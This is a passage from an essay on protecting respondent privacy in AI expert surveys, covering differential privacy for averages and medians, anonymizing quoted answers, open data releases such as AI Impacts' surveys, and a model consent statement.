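Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, gives a slightly weaker guarantee, here with a failure probability of about one in 100,000, but the noise grows only with the square root of the number of waves. This helps only a little over ten waves. Over 36 monthly waves it cuts the noise from 85 points to 37, which is still far too much. The cap on individual changes helps more, but it counts a change from 5% to 95% as only 20 points, so the organizers should choose the cap before seeing the data.

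Medians need a different method because one answer can move a median from 0 to 100% if half the panel says 0 and the other half says 100%. *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (McSherry and Talwar, 2007) describes the exponential mechanism, which picks the published value at random but favors values near the middle of the ranking. With ε = 1, each additional place away from the middle makes a value about 40% less likely. The published value is typically off by about three places out of 60. In a panel with the skewed distribution assumed earlier and a true median of 10%, organizers choosing from values evenly spaced in log-odds would typically publish a value between 8.5% and 12%.

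Over ten waves, this method also fails for a group of 60. With ε = 0.1, each place further from the true median makes a value only 5% less likely to be published, so the published median could be almost anyone's answer. A panel of 339 would do better. Each wave's published median would typically fall between 7.5% and 13%, and each average would have 4.2 points of noise. Differential privacy is therefore realistic for the whole panel or for a single comparison. For regular results on 27 lab staff, organizers will have to rely on fixed groups and rounding.

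### Quotations from written answers

Rounding and noise don't work on written reasons. LEAP's experts wrote over 460,000 words of them in the first three waves, according to Murphy and colleagues. The Forecasting Research Institute publishes some of these reasons as quotations without names. The quotations show readers the panelists' arguments, which an average of 18% leaves out. But leaving out the name may not hide the author, as the tests of language models showed.

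Suppose Ruth explains her estimate by saying, "At both labs I've worked for, the evaluation team heard about launches from the press release, so I don't expect testing to delay anything." Organizers could publish her explanation in three ways.

| Form | What readers see | What it exposes or loses |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | The full sentence | Ruth has worked at two labs, and her colleagues may recognize the complaint |
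| Paraphrase | Some respondents doubt that safety tests will delay product launches | The evidence behind the claim, though a distinctive argument may still point to her |
| Coded theme | Commercial pressure: 14 people | The argument itself |

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) shows how coded themes work. The survey asked what people most misunderstand about AI research, and 74 respondents wrote an answer. One person sorted the answers into 15 categories and another checked the sorting. The most common category, with 13 people, was underestimating how far away human-level AI is at the current rate of progress. Two categories contained only two people each. Categories that small are unlikely to identify anyone in a table with no job details, but a panel that splits its themes by employer should merge them.

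Being identified from written answers could also harm respondents in ways that being linked to a bare estimate wouldn't. Li found that some scientists in Anthropic's released interviews had implicitly criticized their colleagues or described uses of AI that might break their institutions' rules. A panelist who writes frankly about an employer takes a similar risk. *ForecastBench* (2024), which compares human and AI forecasts, was more cautious. It published the median forecasts of 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, but held back the individual forecasts until the team could ensure that the text responses were fully anonymized. Given what language models can now do, ensuring this may take a very long time for some kinds of text.

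A reasonable policy is to publish themes by default, paraphrase arguments that several people made, and quote someone only after they have approved the exact words and any label such as "one mathematician". The next survey could show Ruth the proposed quotation under her code, so nobody would need to look up her name. People with little to fear will probably agree more often, so the published quotations will make the panel sound bolder or more relaxed than it is. The organizers should therefore report how many people refused. They should also never print an estimate beside a quotation or show that two quotations come from the same person.

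### The case for open data

Outsiders need to be able to check surveys of AI experts because these surveys influence policy and public debate, even though everything so far favors publishing less. Articles in *The New York Times*, *The Economist* and *Politico*, among others, cited the 2022 AI Impacts survey. If legislators are going to rely on a figure like "5% chance of extinction", they shouldn't have to take the researchers' word for it.

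The headline numbers also depend on choices that other analysts might make differently. Each respondent to the AI Impacts surveys gave three pairs of answers for a milestone, each consisting of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that turning these into one forecast means fitting a curve to each person's answers and then combining the curves, and that both steps require judgment. Adamczewski could test the alternatives because the individual responses were available. The reanalysis came with open-source code, according to AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

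Data cleaning involves judgment too. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues excluded 555 answers in which the probability of a milestone fell over time, and counted "never" as 100 million years. They report that the exact number of years used for "never" made no difference, and outsiders with the data can check this.

Open data also help catch ordinary mistakes. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) breaks down the answers to a question about whether AI systems will be able to explain their decisions by 2028. The five shares add up to only 80%, with 5% for "very unlikely". Grace and colleagues give 26% for that answer, which brings the total to about 100%. The 5% looks like a typing error on the web page, and anyone with the responses can check.

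Checking a result rarely requires the whole file. To recompute a forecast, an analyst needs each person's three pairs for that question, but not where they work or what they said about regulation. Organizers could therefore publish a separate file for each question, with rounded answers in a new random order and no codes or job details. For a repeated question, each row would contain one person's two answers. Someone who knew Ruth's unusual first answer might find her second, but would learn nothing else about her.

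Separate files can't show whether lab staff answer differently from academics, or whether the same people worry about extinction and favor regulation. Analysts studying these questions would need supervised access to the joined file. That is slower than a download, and it won't satisfy everyone who thinks the data behind public claims should be public. But the separate files let skeptics check the main numbers without anyone's permission, and organizers owe readers at least that much.

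### What the AI Impacts surveys released

The 2022 and 2023 surveys are the best test of open data in this field, because AI Impacts released individual responses from both. On the consent page of its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts explained the terms fairly well. It told respondents that the team would publish a dataset and that their responses would be anonymous "in all public publications", a narrower promise than an anonymous survey. It also named the person who would control the data, warned that authorities could lawfully demand the data, and disclosed that the survey software would report each respondent's location and IP address.

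Grace and colleagues looked up public information about a random sample of 369 respondents to the 2023 survey, such as their gender, citations and the year they started their doctorate, and checked whether these traits were related to the respondents' forecasts. To do this, the team must have been able to connect people to their answers, so the survey was confidential rather than anonymous.

The consent page was less specific about what the public file would contain. It didn't list the columns the team would remove or give a date for deleting names, and it said there were "no known risks". The web pages for both surveys link to anonymized data without listing what the team removed. Names, email addresses and IP addresses are the obvious candidates for removal, but the 2022 questionnaire also asked some respondents for their research area, their years in it, their type of workplace and the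 region where they studied as undergraduates.

Readers could identify many respondents from a public file that kept all four facts. Twenty research areas, ten bands of experience, three types of workplace and seven regions make 4,200 possible combinations. If these were equally common and all 738 respondents had answered all four questions, about 84% would have a unique combination. The true figure would be lower, because real answers cluster and not everyone saw every question.

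A snooper would also know many of the respondents' names. The survey asked respondents whether they wanted to be recognized in print, and AI Impacts thanks more than 200 of them by name on the same page that links to the data. They presumably agreed to this, but they may not have realized that being named makes it easier to confirm which record is theirs. Organizers should either thank respondents by name or publish detailed data. If they do both, they should at least explain the risk to respondents.

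The published charts and tables carry less risk. One chart in the 2023 paper shows 800 people's individual answers about AI's long-run effects, but without any job details. The 2023 web page compares groups by seniority, and 56.3% of respondents with at least 10,000 citations gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5% or more. That percentage could come from as few as 16 people, if nine of them gave that answer. Rounding it to 56% and stating the group's size would help readers judge its reliability while revealing slightly less to anyone trying to work out how individual members answered.

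### A model consent statement

A consent statement should describe what the organizers will do, so they can write it only after choosing a design. The statement below is for an annual panel with an independent key holder, fixed reporting groups and a separate public file for each question. Long assurances can alarm people, so the invitation could contain only the statement's second paragraph and link to the rest. Lawyers and an ethics board would need to adapt the statement.

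> We will ask you about the future of AI once a year until 2029, and you can skip any question or leave at any time. Our research team will see your answers next to a code, not your name or email address. A separate office holds the list that connects codes to names, and its contract forbids it to give us that list. The office will pay you and send reminders, but it will not see your coded answers. It will destroy the list on 31 December 2030. Until then, a court might be able to order both the office and us to hand over our records. We have turned off the recording of internet addresses in the survey software. We will publish results only for groups of at least ten people, and we will delay or withhold a result if comparing it with an earlier one could reveal one person's answer. For each question, we will also publish a file of rounded answers in random order, without codes or facts about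 your job. If we repeat a question, your answers to it will appear together. Outside researchers may analyze the full coded file on our computers if an independent committee approves and they agree not to try to identify anyone. We will check their results before release. We will summarize your written comments together with other people's and quote you only if you approve the exact words. Someone may be able to use software to recognize your writing even without your name. We cannot promise that nobody will ever recognize you, because someone who knows your job or opinions might do so, especially if our files leak. Your employer may be able to see what you type on a work device, so we ask you to use your own. You can ask the office to have us delete your answers, but we cannot remove them from results or files already published.
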